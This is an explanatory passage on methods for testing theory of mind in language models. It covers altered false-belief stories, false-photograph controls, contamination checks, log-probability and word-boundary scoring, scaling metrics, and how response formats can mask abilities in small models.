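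Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, advises researchers to test their exact items and wording on people rather than assume people will find them easy. Trott, Jones and colleagues recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person read only one passage, so nobody could learn the pattern, and typed the missing word on a new page. They then answered two questions about where the object was at the start and at the end.

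The researchers excluded 513 people who got either of these questions wrong, 13 who were not native English speakers and 17 whose answer for the missing word was neither location. The remaining 613 people were right 82.7% of the time, so a model scoring in the low eighties would match people on this test.

That figure depends heavily on the exclusions, which removed 47% of the participants. Accuracy was 73.1% among everyone who named one of the two locations, and 55.8% with no exclusions. GPT-3 scored 74.5%, which is behind people under the strict exclusion rule but ahead of them under either alternative. The researchers chose the strict rule in advance and give a good reason for it. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests that many people (or bots) had not read the passage.

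However, the check questions also remove people who read the passage and misunderstood it. GPT-3 got both questions right on only 86% of the items. A researcher who filters people this way should also report how the model does on the items where it answers both check questions correctly. With about three people per passage, the data give a good overall average but cannot show which passages people find hard.

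### Altering the story so that the belief is true

In the true-belief passages, the character watches the object move. The eight alterations in Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* remove the false belief in less familiar ways. Four of them change Kosinski's story about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, said that Sam cannot read, had a trusted friend tell her what was inside, or had her fill the bag and write the label herself. In the story about the cat, he made the containers transparent, put the cat on top of them instead of inside, or had Mark phone John about the move. The last alteration asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself.

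GPT-3.5, then the newest version of GPT-3, gave the stock answer about the character's belief in all eight. It gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" for the transparent bag, and 99% to Mark thinking the cat was still in the basket.

A small formatting error can change the result on a single item. Ullman originally reported that the model also failed on a second sentence about the transparent bag, concerning what Sam loves eating, but he later traced this failure to an accidental double space in the prompt. "Chocolate" had a probability of 53% with the extra space, whereas "popcorn" had 58% once it was removed.

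The alterations can also introduce faults. In the story with the phone call, Mark says he is going to move the cat and John believes him, but the passage still ends with Kosinski's original statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. This might make a careful reader hesitate.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned Ullman's alterations into a larger test by writing up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's 40 stories and adding true-belief versions of the stories about labelled containers. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on the original stories about moved objects, but none when the containers were transparent or when the object was on top of them. GPT-3-davinci-002, an older model, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two alterations.

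Newer models did better on the original stories and worse on some of the altered ones, so the choice of items determined whether performance seemed to rise or fall. A growing tendency to give the stock false-belief answer would explain both trends. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this tendency. People rarely write down what is obvious, so a model trained on their writing may predict the surprising ending, in which the character is mistaken. Post-training may also teach models to treat every detail of a prompt as important, including a label that the character cannot read. The samples are small, though, with 73 moved-object examples spread over the original stories and four kinds of alteration.

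De Haan and colleagues found that models newer than GPT-4 still have trouble with some altered stories. Sahin and colleagues cite a test in which Sclar and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate stories and select ones that models were likely to get wrong. GPT-4o got 9% of the selected stories right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. Because the program selected for likely failures, these scores show that failures are easy to find, but they don't measure how common failures are in ordinary stories.

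### What a pass or a failure shows

Ullman argues that one failure can outweigh many successes. If a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should give it 99% for multiplication, because it has probably memorised a table. The argument is sound when the failed item requires only the ability in question.

The transparent bag also requires common sense about seeing. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed this kind of story one step at a time to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that somebody who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could fail to make that inference and still handle beliefs well once it knows what the character saw.

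Ullman's later paper with Hu and Sosa cites an experiment in which people also did worse on the altered stories, although still significantly better than the models. The three researchers recommend that anyone who writes such items list the extra demands the items make and add controls for each demand. For the transparent bag, a researcher might ask, as a control, what Sam can see through the plastic. If a model fails that question, the researcher can learn little from its answer about her belief.

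Written stories can also mislead readers through details that people watching a puppet show would not notice. Hu, Sosa and Ullman give the example of a bag whose finder cannot smell or taste what is inside. Anyone watching the scene would take this for granted, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that the label matters. They also criticise one of Shapira and colleagues' items, in which a hard drive is "confusingly" labelled, because the word makes readers expect somebody to be confused, although nobody is in the intended answer.

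These disputes reflect a disagreement about what it means to have theory of mind. When people infer a mental state from an action, a model could match them by giving the same answer or by using the same procedure to reach it. A large enough multiplication table gives the same answers as a person who can multiply, but by a different method. Hu, Sosa and Ullman think that most claims in favour of theory of mind in language models rest on matching answers, and most claims against it on signs that the procedures differ. They consider whether the procedures match to be the more important question.

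A bigger model can hold a bigger lookup table, so scores could improve with size even if f′ remained a lookup. Varied items make this explanation less plausible, since the table would have to cover more and more unrelated cases, but they can't rule it out. A researcher who has only test scores should claim only that the behaviour appears with scale.

Ivanova describes how researchers can check almost any item by deleting the part that the answer depends on. Her example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of everyday knowledge. One item states that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too small" and asks what is too small. The paired item replaces "small" with "large", which changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy. By 2020, language models were getting more than 90% of such items right. Elazar and colleagues then removed the first half of each sentence, or the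 two nouns, so that nothing in the text favoured either answer. Models still beat chance, which meant word associations had been inflating their scores.

The equivalent for the story about Sean would be to delete everything that indicates whether he saw the move. The true-belief and false-belief versions should then produce the same answers. If they don't, some other difference in wording reveals the answer.

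Ivanova also warns against relying on large numbers of unchecked items. The original Winograd set had fewer than 300 items, all written by experts. A later set had thousands, written by crowdworkers and filtered by software, and it contained typing errors and items that assumed anyone good at maths must be a professor. Items written by a language model may also resemble its training text or follow patterns that models predict especially easily. A language model wrote Gandhi and colleagues' oat-milk stories, so they need checking for these problems.

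### Outdated photographs as a control

A model could pass even a perfectly balanced set of true-belief and false-belief stories by keeping track of outdated information in general, without treating beliefs as anything special. Developmental psychologists control for this with the false-photograph task. For example, a photographer takes a picture of a food truck on Elm Avenue, the owner then drives the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where the photograph shows the truck. The answer is the old location, as in a false-belief story, but nobody in the story has to hold a false belief.

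Sahin and colleagues compared belief stories with photograph stories and short Python programs. In the programs, a second variable refers either to a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes, or to the original list itself, which shows the new values. Their main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has 1,920 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed in whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date. They then copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other and measured how much the model's answer changed.

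Mostly the same heads mattered in all three tasks. Across the 1,920 heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.90 with those for code. Most of the heads that mattered were in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48, and a largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer itself.

The researchers also changed the output of 22 of the heads directly, using the average difference between outdated and up-to-date prompts. The difference measured on photographs moved the model's answers about beliefs by 23.2 in log odds, compared with 20.9 for the difference measured on beliefs. The transfer was weaker in the other direction. On photograph prompts, the difference measured on beliefs had 68% of the effect of the one measured on photographs.

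To claim that belief tracking appears with scale, a researcher should give every model false-photograph items that match the false-belief items in length and word order. If scores on both rise together, the false-belief scores are not evidence that the models have gained an ability specific to minds. If false-belief scores rise later or more slowly, the models still lack something that the false-belief items require and the false-photograph items do not. True-belief controls cannot make this distinction, because a model using a general mechanism for outdated information would also answer them correctly.

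Sahin and colleagues do not conclude that the model lacks theory of mind. They found no heads devoted to beliefs, but such heads may exist, and a general mechanism could be one part of a larger ability. They used three story templates with a simple structure, so the model might still be following a very abstract template. They did not test beliefs about beliefs, or characters who change their minds more than once. Both models they studied had been through post-training, so the study also does not show whether these heads develop during pretraining.

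In Sahin and colleagues' stories, the false-belief answer is always the location mentioned first, a flaw that Trott, Jones and colleagues' design avoids. Heads that respond to word order would therefore look just like heads that respond to outdated beliefs. To control for this, Sahin and colleagues held the answer's position constant in the programs, and the heads kept roughly 90% or more of their effect. This makes word order an unlikely explanation, although they did not run the same control on the stories.

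### Checking whether the model has seen the test

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, can make an ability seem to appear with scale. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, so scores on a contaminated test may rise with size even if the models have no ability to reason about beliefs. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably contained theory-of-mind tests from earlier studies. Shapira and colleagues found that models tended to do better on older tests than on newer ones. Contamination would explain this, but so would researchers writing harder tests as models improve.

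Checking for leaks requires access to the training text. If that text is publicly available, a researcher can search it for each item word for word, then for long runs of shared words, and then for passages with the same plot but different names. The last search matters because, as Ivanova points out, a model can carry a memorised answer over to an item that merely replaces "trophy" with "prize". The researcher can then compare scores on items found in the training text with scores on the rest, and write new items to the same design as a further check. If models score much higher on the old items than on the new ones, memorisation is the likely reason.

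None of these searches is possible when a model's developer keeps the training data secret. Shapira and colleagues call claims of emergence in such models unfalsifiable, because outsiders cannot rule out training on related tests, on textbook descriptions of them or on users' conversations. Fresh items help, but less than they do with open models. Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe a problem they call "training away", in which a company keeps updating its model on examples that people have shown it fails. The model then seems to improve without changing how it solves the problem. They propose testing models that anyone can download, since these do not change after release. Ullman had earlier declined to turn his own alterations into a systematic test because future models could train on it.

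New items may also end up in training data once they are published. Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote their passages from scratch so that GPT-3 could not have seen them, and then put their data online. Trott and colleagues cite this novelty as a reason for reusing the passages in their study of 41 open models. But developers trained most of those models on text collected after the passages became public. For these newer models, only a search of the training data can show whether the passages were new.

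## Scoring answers by log probability

The smallest models in a family may not answer a question at all, but a researcher can still score them by stopping the passage just before the answer and reading the probability each model assigns to each candidate as the next word. The score can also register changes too small to alter a model's answer. The main decision is what to compare the right answer's probability with, because different comparisons can produce very different curves.

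### From a passage to a log odds

In the story about Sean, Anna moves his book from a box to a basket while he is out, and the passage ends "Sean thinks the book is in the". The researcher runs the model on this passage and reads the probabilities of "box" and "basket" as the next word. Trott and colleagues did this for all 192 passages with each of their 41 models. They then subtracted the log probability of the place where the object ended up from that of the place where it started:

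log odds = log p(start) − log p(end)

A positive value means that the model gives the starting place a higher probability than the new place, which is correct if Sean missed the move. If he saw it, the value should be negative. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure with base-2 logarithms, so a value of 1 means the starting place is twice as probable. The examples below use natural logarithms, where the same ratio gives a value of 0.69.

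Many words consist of more than one token. The probability of such a word is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

log p(word) = log p(token 1 | passage) + log p(token 2 | passage, token 1) + …

Suppose that "box" is a single token with a probability of 0.2. "Basket" is two tokens, "bas" with a probability of 0.05 and "ket" with a probability of 0.98 after "bas". The log probability of "box" is −1.61, and that of "basket" is −3.00 − 0.02 = −3.02. The log odds are therefore 1.41, so the model assigns "box" about four times the probability of "basket".

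In many widely used models, the space before a word is part of the word's first token, so the passage should end without a space and the candidate answer should begin with one. If the passage ends with a space, the model has to continue from a token sequence that was rare in its training data.

Trott and colleagues put people's answers on the same scale by taking the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the shares of participants who chose each place. With only about three people per passage, everyone will often choose the same place, which makes the log odds infinite. A common remedy is to add half a response to each count. If all three people chose the box, the log odds would then be log(3.5/0.5), or 1.95.

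### Where a word ends

Summing the log probabilities of a word's tokens can slightly overstate the word's probability, because the same tokens may begin a longer word. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example "She saw the mark". The probability of the token "mark" includes cases in which the next token is "er" and the word is "marker". The problem affects models whose tokens mark where a word begins rather than where it ends, including the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral.

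To correct it, let B be the total probability of all tokens that would start a new word or end the text. The researcher calculates B twice, once right after the passage and once after the candidate word:

p(word) = p(its tokens | passage) × B(after the word) / B(after the passage)

Both values come from the same run of the model, so the correction costs almost nothing. B(after the passage) is the same for both candidates and cancels in the log odds, which leaves

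corrected log odds = log odds + log [B(after "box") / B(after "basket")]

Suppose B is 0.97 after "box" but 0.90 after "basket", because "basket" could continue as "basketball". The correction then adds 0.07, which would change the answer only if the two words were nearly tied.

The researcher also has to decide whether a punctuation mark counts as the start of a new word. Pimentel and Meister leave this to the researcher's definition of a word. The choice matters a great deal when the answer ends a sentence, because the most likely token after "box" is a full stop, and a correction that left out punctuation would discard most of the cases where the model had finished its answer.

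Pimentel and Meister used corrected probabilities to repeat studies of how long people take to read a word and why some words are longer than others. Some measurements changed by a statistically significant amount, but the conclusions stayed the same. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* applies the correction to the passages that Trott and colleagues scored by summing over tokens. The correction is worth making in a study of scale because small models often assign nearly equal probabilities to the competing answers.

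### Longer answers and synonyms

Every additional token lowers the sum, so summed log probabilities tend to favour short answers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes several adjustments. A researcher can divide the sum by the answer's length in tokens or in bytes, the units in which computers store text. The researcher can instead subtract the answer's log probability without the question, for example after the bare prompt "Answer:". The resulting score, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises the answer's probability.

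Dividing by length can misrank answers that are single words. In the example above, "box" is four times as probable as "basket", but "basket" wins per token, by −1.51 to −1.61, and per character, by −0.50 to −0.54. The second token of "basket" is almost certain given the first, so averaging over tokens raises the word's score. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, makes a similar objection to dividing by characters, which can change the ranking of "yes" and "no" merely because "no" is shorter. For false-belief items with one-word answers, the plain sum is the better choice. It is the log probability of the whole word, so it can also be compared between model families that split words differently.

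Adjusting scores is easier to justify when the options are phrases or sentences of different lengths, although the gain may be small. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared scoring methods on 26 models with 2 billion parameters each. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters did better in 55% of its comparisons with the alternatives. PMI was best at separating these small models from chance but worst at showing steady improvement during training. In three larger models, PMI no longer had an advantage in separating models from chance.

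A different problem arises when several expressions mean the same thing. Holtzman, West and colleagues point out in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even if both are right. If only "computer" is among the options, it may score lower than a wrong answer that has no synonyms. They correct for this with a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares each option's probability given the question with its probability in that kind of task generally.

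*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that synonyms can't change which answer ranks first if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If "box" has 0.55 and "basket" 0.30, the gap is 0.25 and only 0.15 lies elsewhere, so "box" would still rank first. In the earlier example, about 0.75 lies elsewhere and the gap is 0.15, so the condition fails. Small models will usually fail it because they spread most of their probability over words unrelated to the story.

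The passages that Trott, Jones and colleagues used name both places twice, which reduces the problem by making a model more likely to repeat those words. The model could still continue with "same place he left it", which is correct in the false-belief version but doesn't add to the probability of "box". Researchers should therefore report the combined probability of the two candidate answers for each model size. If it is very low, the log odds compare two continuations that the model would hardly ever produce.

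### How the link with scale weakens

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined the steps that turn the log probability of the right answer into the final mark on a multiple-choice test, to find where the connection with scale is lost. Three of them had written the 2023 critique that blamed many apparent jumps on the choice of metric.

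The researchers used five open model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared models of different sizes in some cases and checkpoints of one model in others. They estimated the computation used to train each model or checkpoint as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. For each question, they then calculated how closely the score correlated with computation within a family. A benchmark with a thousand questions yields a thousand correlations per family, so the researchers could see what share of them was high.

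The table shows the scores for ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions. The last column gives the share of questions whose score had a rank correlation above 0.75 with computation.

| Step | Calculation | Depends on the wrong options? | Questions above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | log p(correct) | No | about 90% |
| Probability | p(correct) | No | about 90% |
| Share among the options | p(correct) / sum of p over all options | Yes | about 40% |
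| Brier score | Squared differences between the shares and the truth, summed | Yes | little or no change |
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct option has the largest share, otherwise 0 | Yes | lower still |

Most of the loss comes at the third step, when the wrong options enter the calculation. As models grow, the probability of the right answer usually rises, but the probabilities of the wrong answers change much less predictably. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a model that assigns 0.4 to the correct option on a question with four options. The model gets the question right if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, but not if it puts more than 0.4 on one wrong option. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. For each of three kinds of correlation, the expected ordering of the scores held in at least 82% of the combinations that Schaeffer and colleagues checked.

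Most of these correlations rest on only seven to thirteen models or checkpoints, so individual values are rough. The fall from 90% to 40% is still convincing, since the models and questions are the same at both steps. A high rank correlation means that a score tends to rise with computation, but the rise may not be smooth. A score that rose slowly and then jumped would have a perfect rank correlation, so the study shows which scores follow scale reliably but not whether any of them jumps.

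The Brier score smoothed away LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 critique, but it doesn't restore the connection with scale, since it can't recover the information lost when wrong options are included in the scoring. This qualifies the critique, because the average curve may look smooth even when nobody can predict which questions the next model will get right.

For questions with two options, this limit follows from the formulas. Let L be the log odds of the correct answer over the wrong one. Then

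share = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) and Brier score = 2 × (1 − share)²

All three quantities therefore rank models identically on any one item (a lower Brier score is better), though the choice between them changes the shape of a curve. The log odds that researchers use for false-belief stories thus belong at the third step of the table, after the main loss.

### Three models and one story

An invented example makes the difference between the scores easier to see. Maria leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out. Tom moves them to a jar. The passage ends "Maria thinks the keys are in the", so the correct answer is "drawer". Three models of increasing size give these probabilities:

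| Model | "drawer" (correct) | "jar" (wrong) | Log probability of "drawer" | Share among the two | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | −6.91 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.012 | 0.008 | −4.42 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.15 | −2.30 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0 |

The models improve steadily when scored by the log probability of "drawer", but when they are scored by accuracy, an ability appears in the medium model and disappears in the large one. The Brier score follows the same pattern as accuracy here. The large model has the worst Brier score, even though it gives the right answer a hundred times more probability than the small model does.

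The log probability rises because the larger models better predict how the sentence might end. Together, the two places in the story get 0.2% of the small model's probability and 25% of the large one's. The wrong answer's probability grows 125-fold, more than the right answer's. Anything that improves a model's predictions of short stories would have this effect, including a larger vocabulary, a longer memory for nouns, or learned associations between keys and places such as drawers and jars. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in real models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options on several benchmarks tended to rise together as computation increased.

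A smooth curve of log probabilities therefore can't show that belief tracking develops smoothly, because it may only reflect smooth growth in fluency. The accuracy curve also can't show that belief tracking appeared and then disappeared, because all three models give the answer words fairly similar probabilities, and a slight preference for one word could have decided the answer.

### Comparing false-belief and true-belief versions

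To separate belief tracking from fluency, the researcher needs the same story with one change: Maria watches Tom move the keys. Suppose that the small and medium models give exactly the same probabilities as before, while the large model now gives "drawer" 0.02 and "jar" 0.23. The log odds of "drawer" over "jar" are then:

| Model | Maria misses the move | Maria sees the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
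| Small | −0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Large | −0.41 | −2.44 | 2.04 |

The medium model passed the false-belief item only because it prefers "drawer" whatever Maria saw. The large model failed the item, yet it is the only one whose answer depends on what she saw. For the large model, the odds of "drawer" are almost eight times as high when Maria misses the move as when she sees it. As with the oat-milk stories, the measure of belief tracking is the difference between the two versions, here in log odds:

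belief sensitivity = log odds (false belief) − log odds (true belief)

Subtracting removes whatever the two versions have in common. If "drawer" gets a higher probability because the word is frequent, because people keep keys in drawers or because the passage mentions it first, this adds the same amount to both log odds and cancels. The PMI correction also cancels, because it subtracts a fixed amount for each word. Dividing by length does not cancel, because it shrinks the longer word's log probabilities more, which is another reason to leave one-word answers unadjusted.

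Trott and colleagues tested for this difference in each model with a regression that predicted each passage's log odds from the four features that vary between versions. They counted a model as sensitive to the character's belief state if leaving that feature out made the fit significantly worse. Because they ran this test on 41 models, they required stronger evidence to allow for chance findings.

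The difference has two weaknesses. It can be large even when a model answers half the questions wrongly, as the large model does here, because a strong preference for one word can outweigh the model's sensitivity to what a character saw. Researchers should therefore also report accuracy on each version. The difference can also grow because larger models tend to be more confident in general. If training merely doubled all of a model's log odds, the difference would double without any new understanding of beliefs. The false-photograph control helps here too, because greater confidence would also widen the difference on those stories.

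### Which scores predict task performance

These scores are useful to AI developers, who want to predict from small, cheap models how a large one will perform. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models on 25 different collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They compared how well different scores from the smaller models predicted which collection would produce the most accurate 1-billion-parameter model. For most small sizes, the probability of the correct answer did at least as well as any other score. On two programming tests that small models almost always fail, using this probability instead of accuracy raised the share of correct predictions from around chance to 80%.

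The combined probability of all the answers, right and wrong, predicted about as well as the probability of the correct answer alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the combined probability may show how much a model has read about the subject. This result supports the point about fluency, since a score that gives the same credit to right and wrong answers can't be measuring the ability to tell them apart. Accuracy and the scores that penalise wrong answers tended to become the better predictors closer to the full size. SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, was hard to predict at every size, so the good results for science questions may not carry over to social tasks.

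*Signal and Noise* (2025) reports similar gains from bits per byte, the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Replacing each benchmark's usual metric with bits per byte improved predictions from 150 million to 1 billion parameters on 90% of the benchmarks, and reduced forecast error for 13-billion-parameter models on 73% of the benchmarks.

Qian and colleagues' comparison suggests that the best score depends on a model's size. They rated each score by how steadily it rose during training, how clearly it separated models' performance from chance, and how consistently it ranked models from one checkpoint to the next. The figures below show how often a score beat its alternatives when the rest of the test was the same.

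| Score and criterion | Models with 2 billion parameters | Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer, all criteria | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy, all criteria | 6% | 37% |
| Probability of the correct answer, steady rise only | 92% | 44% |
| Accuracy, steady rise only | 9% | 53% |

For the larger models, accuracy rose more steadily than the probability of the correct answer. The comparison included only three larger models, from different developers, and Qian and colleagues call the differences suggestive. They also warn that a score can do well on all three criteria while measuring something narrow.

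Researchers studying emergence argue in a circle if they choose a score because it improves steadily with scale, then cite that steady improvement as evidence that the ability has no jump. They should choose a score based on what it measures, before seeing the curves.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, question whether likelihood scores are needed to forecast benchmark accuracy. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that log probability, loss and the Brier score all tracked accuracy closely. But predicting accuracy directly from training compute worked better than first predicting a likelihood score and then converting it into accuracy. The average relative error was about 2% for the direct method and over 6% for the two-step methods, because errors in the first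 step carried over into the second.

This seems to conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that accuracy is only loosely related to scale. However, they looked at single questions and at models from several developers, whereas Krajewski and colleagues averaged over whole benchmarks and trained all their models in the same way. A false-belief test built from 12 scenarios is closer to what Schaeffer and colleagues studied. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their curves only to models at least five percentage points above chance. Claims about emergence concern the models below that point, where accuracy is not very informative but a likelihood score may still show a trend.

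Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well 18 models predicted each token of whole written solutions to hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. A weighted combination of 80 such measures ranked the models on unseen tests with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. No single measure came close to the combination, but the researchers had to fit its weights using results on other tests. One could try the same with written explanations of why Maria will look in the drawer, but a good score might again reflect fluency, so each explanation would need a true-belief counterpart.

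### Models that hide their probabilities

These calculations require access to a model's probabilities. Trott, Jones and colleagues could get them for GPT-3 in 2022, but OpenAI has since withdrawn the version they used. If a company returns only text, researchers can't calculate log odds, correct for word boundaries or see how much probability lies outside the two answers. If it returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, the less likely answer may be missing.

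Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Kosinski did with GPT-4. This works when both answers are common. The large model in the example gives "drawer" a probability of 0.10 and "jar" 0.15, so about 400 attempts would bring the expected difference to twice its standard error. The small model would need about 220,000. Counting also can't reveal a slight shift in a model that gives the same answer practically every time.

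Models that reason at length before answering are also harder to score, even when their probabilities are public. The probability of "drawer" immediately after the passage can differ from the probability that the model will answer "drawer" after several paragraphs of reasoning. To estimate the second probability, the researcher has to let the model reason repeatedly and average over the results.

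Patel and colleagues' method needs only the text of the expert solutions, so a closed model can write them but can't be tested with the method. Studies that test closed models therefore usually have to use the share of correct answers. If a chart shows log odds for small open models and percentages for large closed ones, the change of metric alone could produce an apparent jump.

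## Choosing a response format that small models can follow

A researcher who gives a model a false-belief story must also decide how the model should answer. The model could finish a sentence, pick option 1 or 2, reply yes or no, or write an answer in its own words. Each format requires something besides the ability under test, such as understanding the question or sticking to the listed options. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands, and have argued for decades about how much they explain why young children fail false-belief tasks.

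### Why three-year-olds fail

In the Sally-Anne task, the best-known version for children, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away. From the age of four or five, most children say that Sally will look in the basket, while three-year-olds tend to choose the box. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) describe two explanations in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* Three-year-olds may not yet understand that a belief can be false, or they may understand this but fail because the task overloads their memory, self-control or language.

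The question itself can confuse young children. According to Scott and Roby (2015), in *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task*, a child may take "Where will Sally look for her marble?" to mean where she ought to look, or where she will have to look in the end. The right answer to both is the box, where the marble is. Young children do better when the experimenter asks where Sally will look *first*.

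Scott and Roby tested the effect of making a task harder to follow. They read 56 three-year-olds a false-belief story and measured which of two final pictures the children looked at longer. When the story was clear, the children looked longer at the picture that matched the character's false belief. When one line of the story was ambiguous, only children in the top quarter for verbal ability did so. The added demand hid the ability in children with lower verbal ability.

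Making a task easier can also remove the need for the ability being tested. Ghrear and colleagues acted out stories with four boxes for 230 children. When the children did not know which box the object had moved to, three-year-olds did as well as five- and six-year-olds. But these children knew of only one box that had ever held the object, so they could have pointed to it without considering anybody's belief.

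### How a format can produce a jump

Suppose four models of increasing size all know the right answer to 90% of the questions in a test. They differ only in how often they follow the instruction "Respond with 1 or 2": 5%, 10%, 60% and 95% of the time. If they guess the rest of the time, they will score 52%, 54%, 74% and 88%. The ability seems to appear between the second model and the third, although all four have it.

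Continuous scoring does not solve this problem, so the researcher has to use a different response format. If a model cannot follow the instruction, the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" are unrelated to the story, and their log odds don't measure what it knows.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways to test what a model has learned. To test whether a model has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb, a researcher can measure this directly by giving it "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are". The researcher can also use a prompt that quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, then compare the same two probabilities after the question. Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models, with tasks covering word prediction, plausibility and grammar.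 Direct measurement nearly always gave the better score, though the exceptions included the smallest model on word prediction. The further a prompt departed from plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones.

Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about language does not prove that it lacks the knowledge. They did not examine whether the difference between the methods depends on scale.

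### Hu and Frank's test across sizes

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) predicted that demanding formats would hurt small models most, just as they hurt young children most. They tested 13 open base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families. They tested each of four abilities in a more demanding format and a less demanding one.

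| Ability | More demanding format | Less demanding format | Interaction between size and format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | Write the missing numbers | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers | z = 2.63, p = 0.009 |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a trick puzzle | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one | Not significant |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read the word's probability straight after the passage | t = 7.65, p = 0.005 |
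| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | z = 2.00, p = 0.046 |

The analogies came from Webb and colleagues. One is a grid with a missing entry. The first row is [5 9 3] [8 9 2] [1 9 7], the second is [8 4 7] [1 4 3] [5 4 2], and the third is [1 2 2] [5 2 7] followed by a gap. The middle digit stays the same within a row, and the outer digits reappear in a different order in each row, so the answer is [8 2 3]. The trick puzzles came from Hagendorff and Fabi. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3.

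Hu and Frank called the difference between the two formats the demand gap, and measured it in log odds for the tasks marked right or wrong. The gap shrank significantly as models got larger for three of the four abilities. The size at which an ability seems to appear therefore depends partly on the format.

The analogy result has a weakness, because guessing helps in one format and not in the other. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest. It will get k of the written answers right, and (1 + k)/2 of the choices between two options. The gap in log odds is then

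log((1 + k)/k)

This falls from 2.4 when k is 10% to 0.8 when k is 80%, even though neither format is harder to follow. A longer list of options reduces the fall but doesn't eliminate it. The word prediction and grammar results don't have this problem, because guessing has the same value in both formats.

Pythia was the exception, with a gap that stayed roughly flat across sizes for both kinds of reasoning. Hu and Frank suspect this is because it was trained on much less text. The exception matters because Pythia contributed five sizes, more than any other family, while Llama-2 came next with three. On grammar, OLMo's gap was also fairly flat. Neither family did much better than chance at any size when asked outright, so their gaps had little room to shrink.

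Hu and Frank avoided comparisons between model families by testing a single model, OLMo 7B, at 10 checkpoints during training, on analogies and word prediction. The less demanding format gave better scores earlier in training, and the interaction between format and training time was significant for both abilities (z = 2.64 and t = 24.41). In word prediction, the word's probability soon levelled off at a high value when measured directly, but kept rising when measured after a question. A researcher who used only the question would have concluded that the model learned to predict these words later than it did. Hu and Frank left out the other two abilities because the fully trained model still did poorly on them in the more demanding format.

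### What the retests say about the original claims

Larger models did no better on the trick puzzles in either format. They strongly preferred the tempting answer, which fits Hagendorff and Fabi's report that such answers become more common as models grow. The small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred unusual answers to both. The two-option format therefore gave them credit for a solution they would almost never have written.

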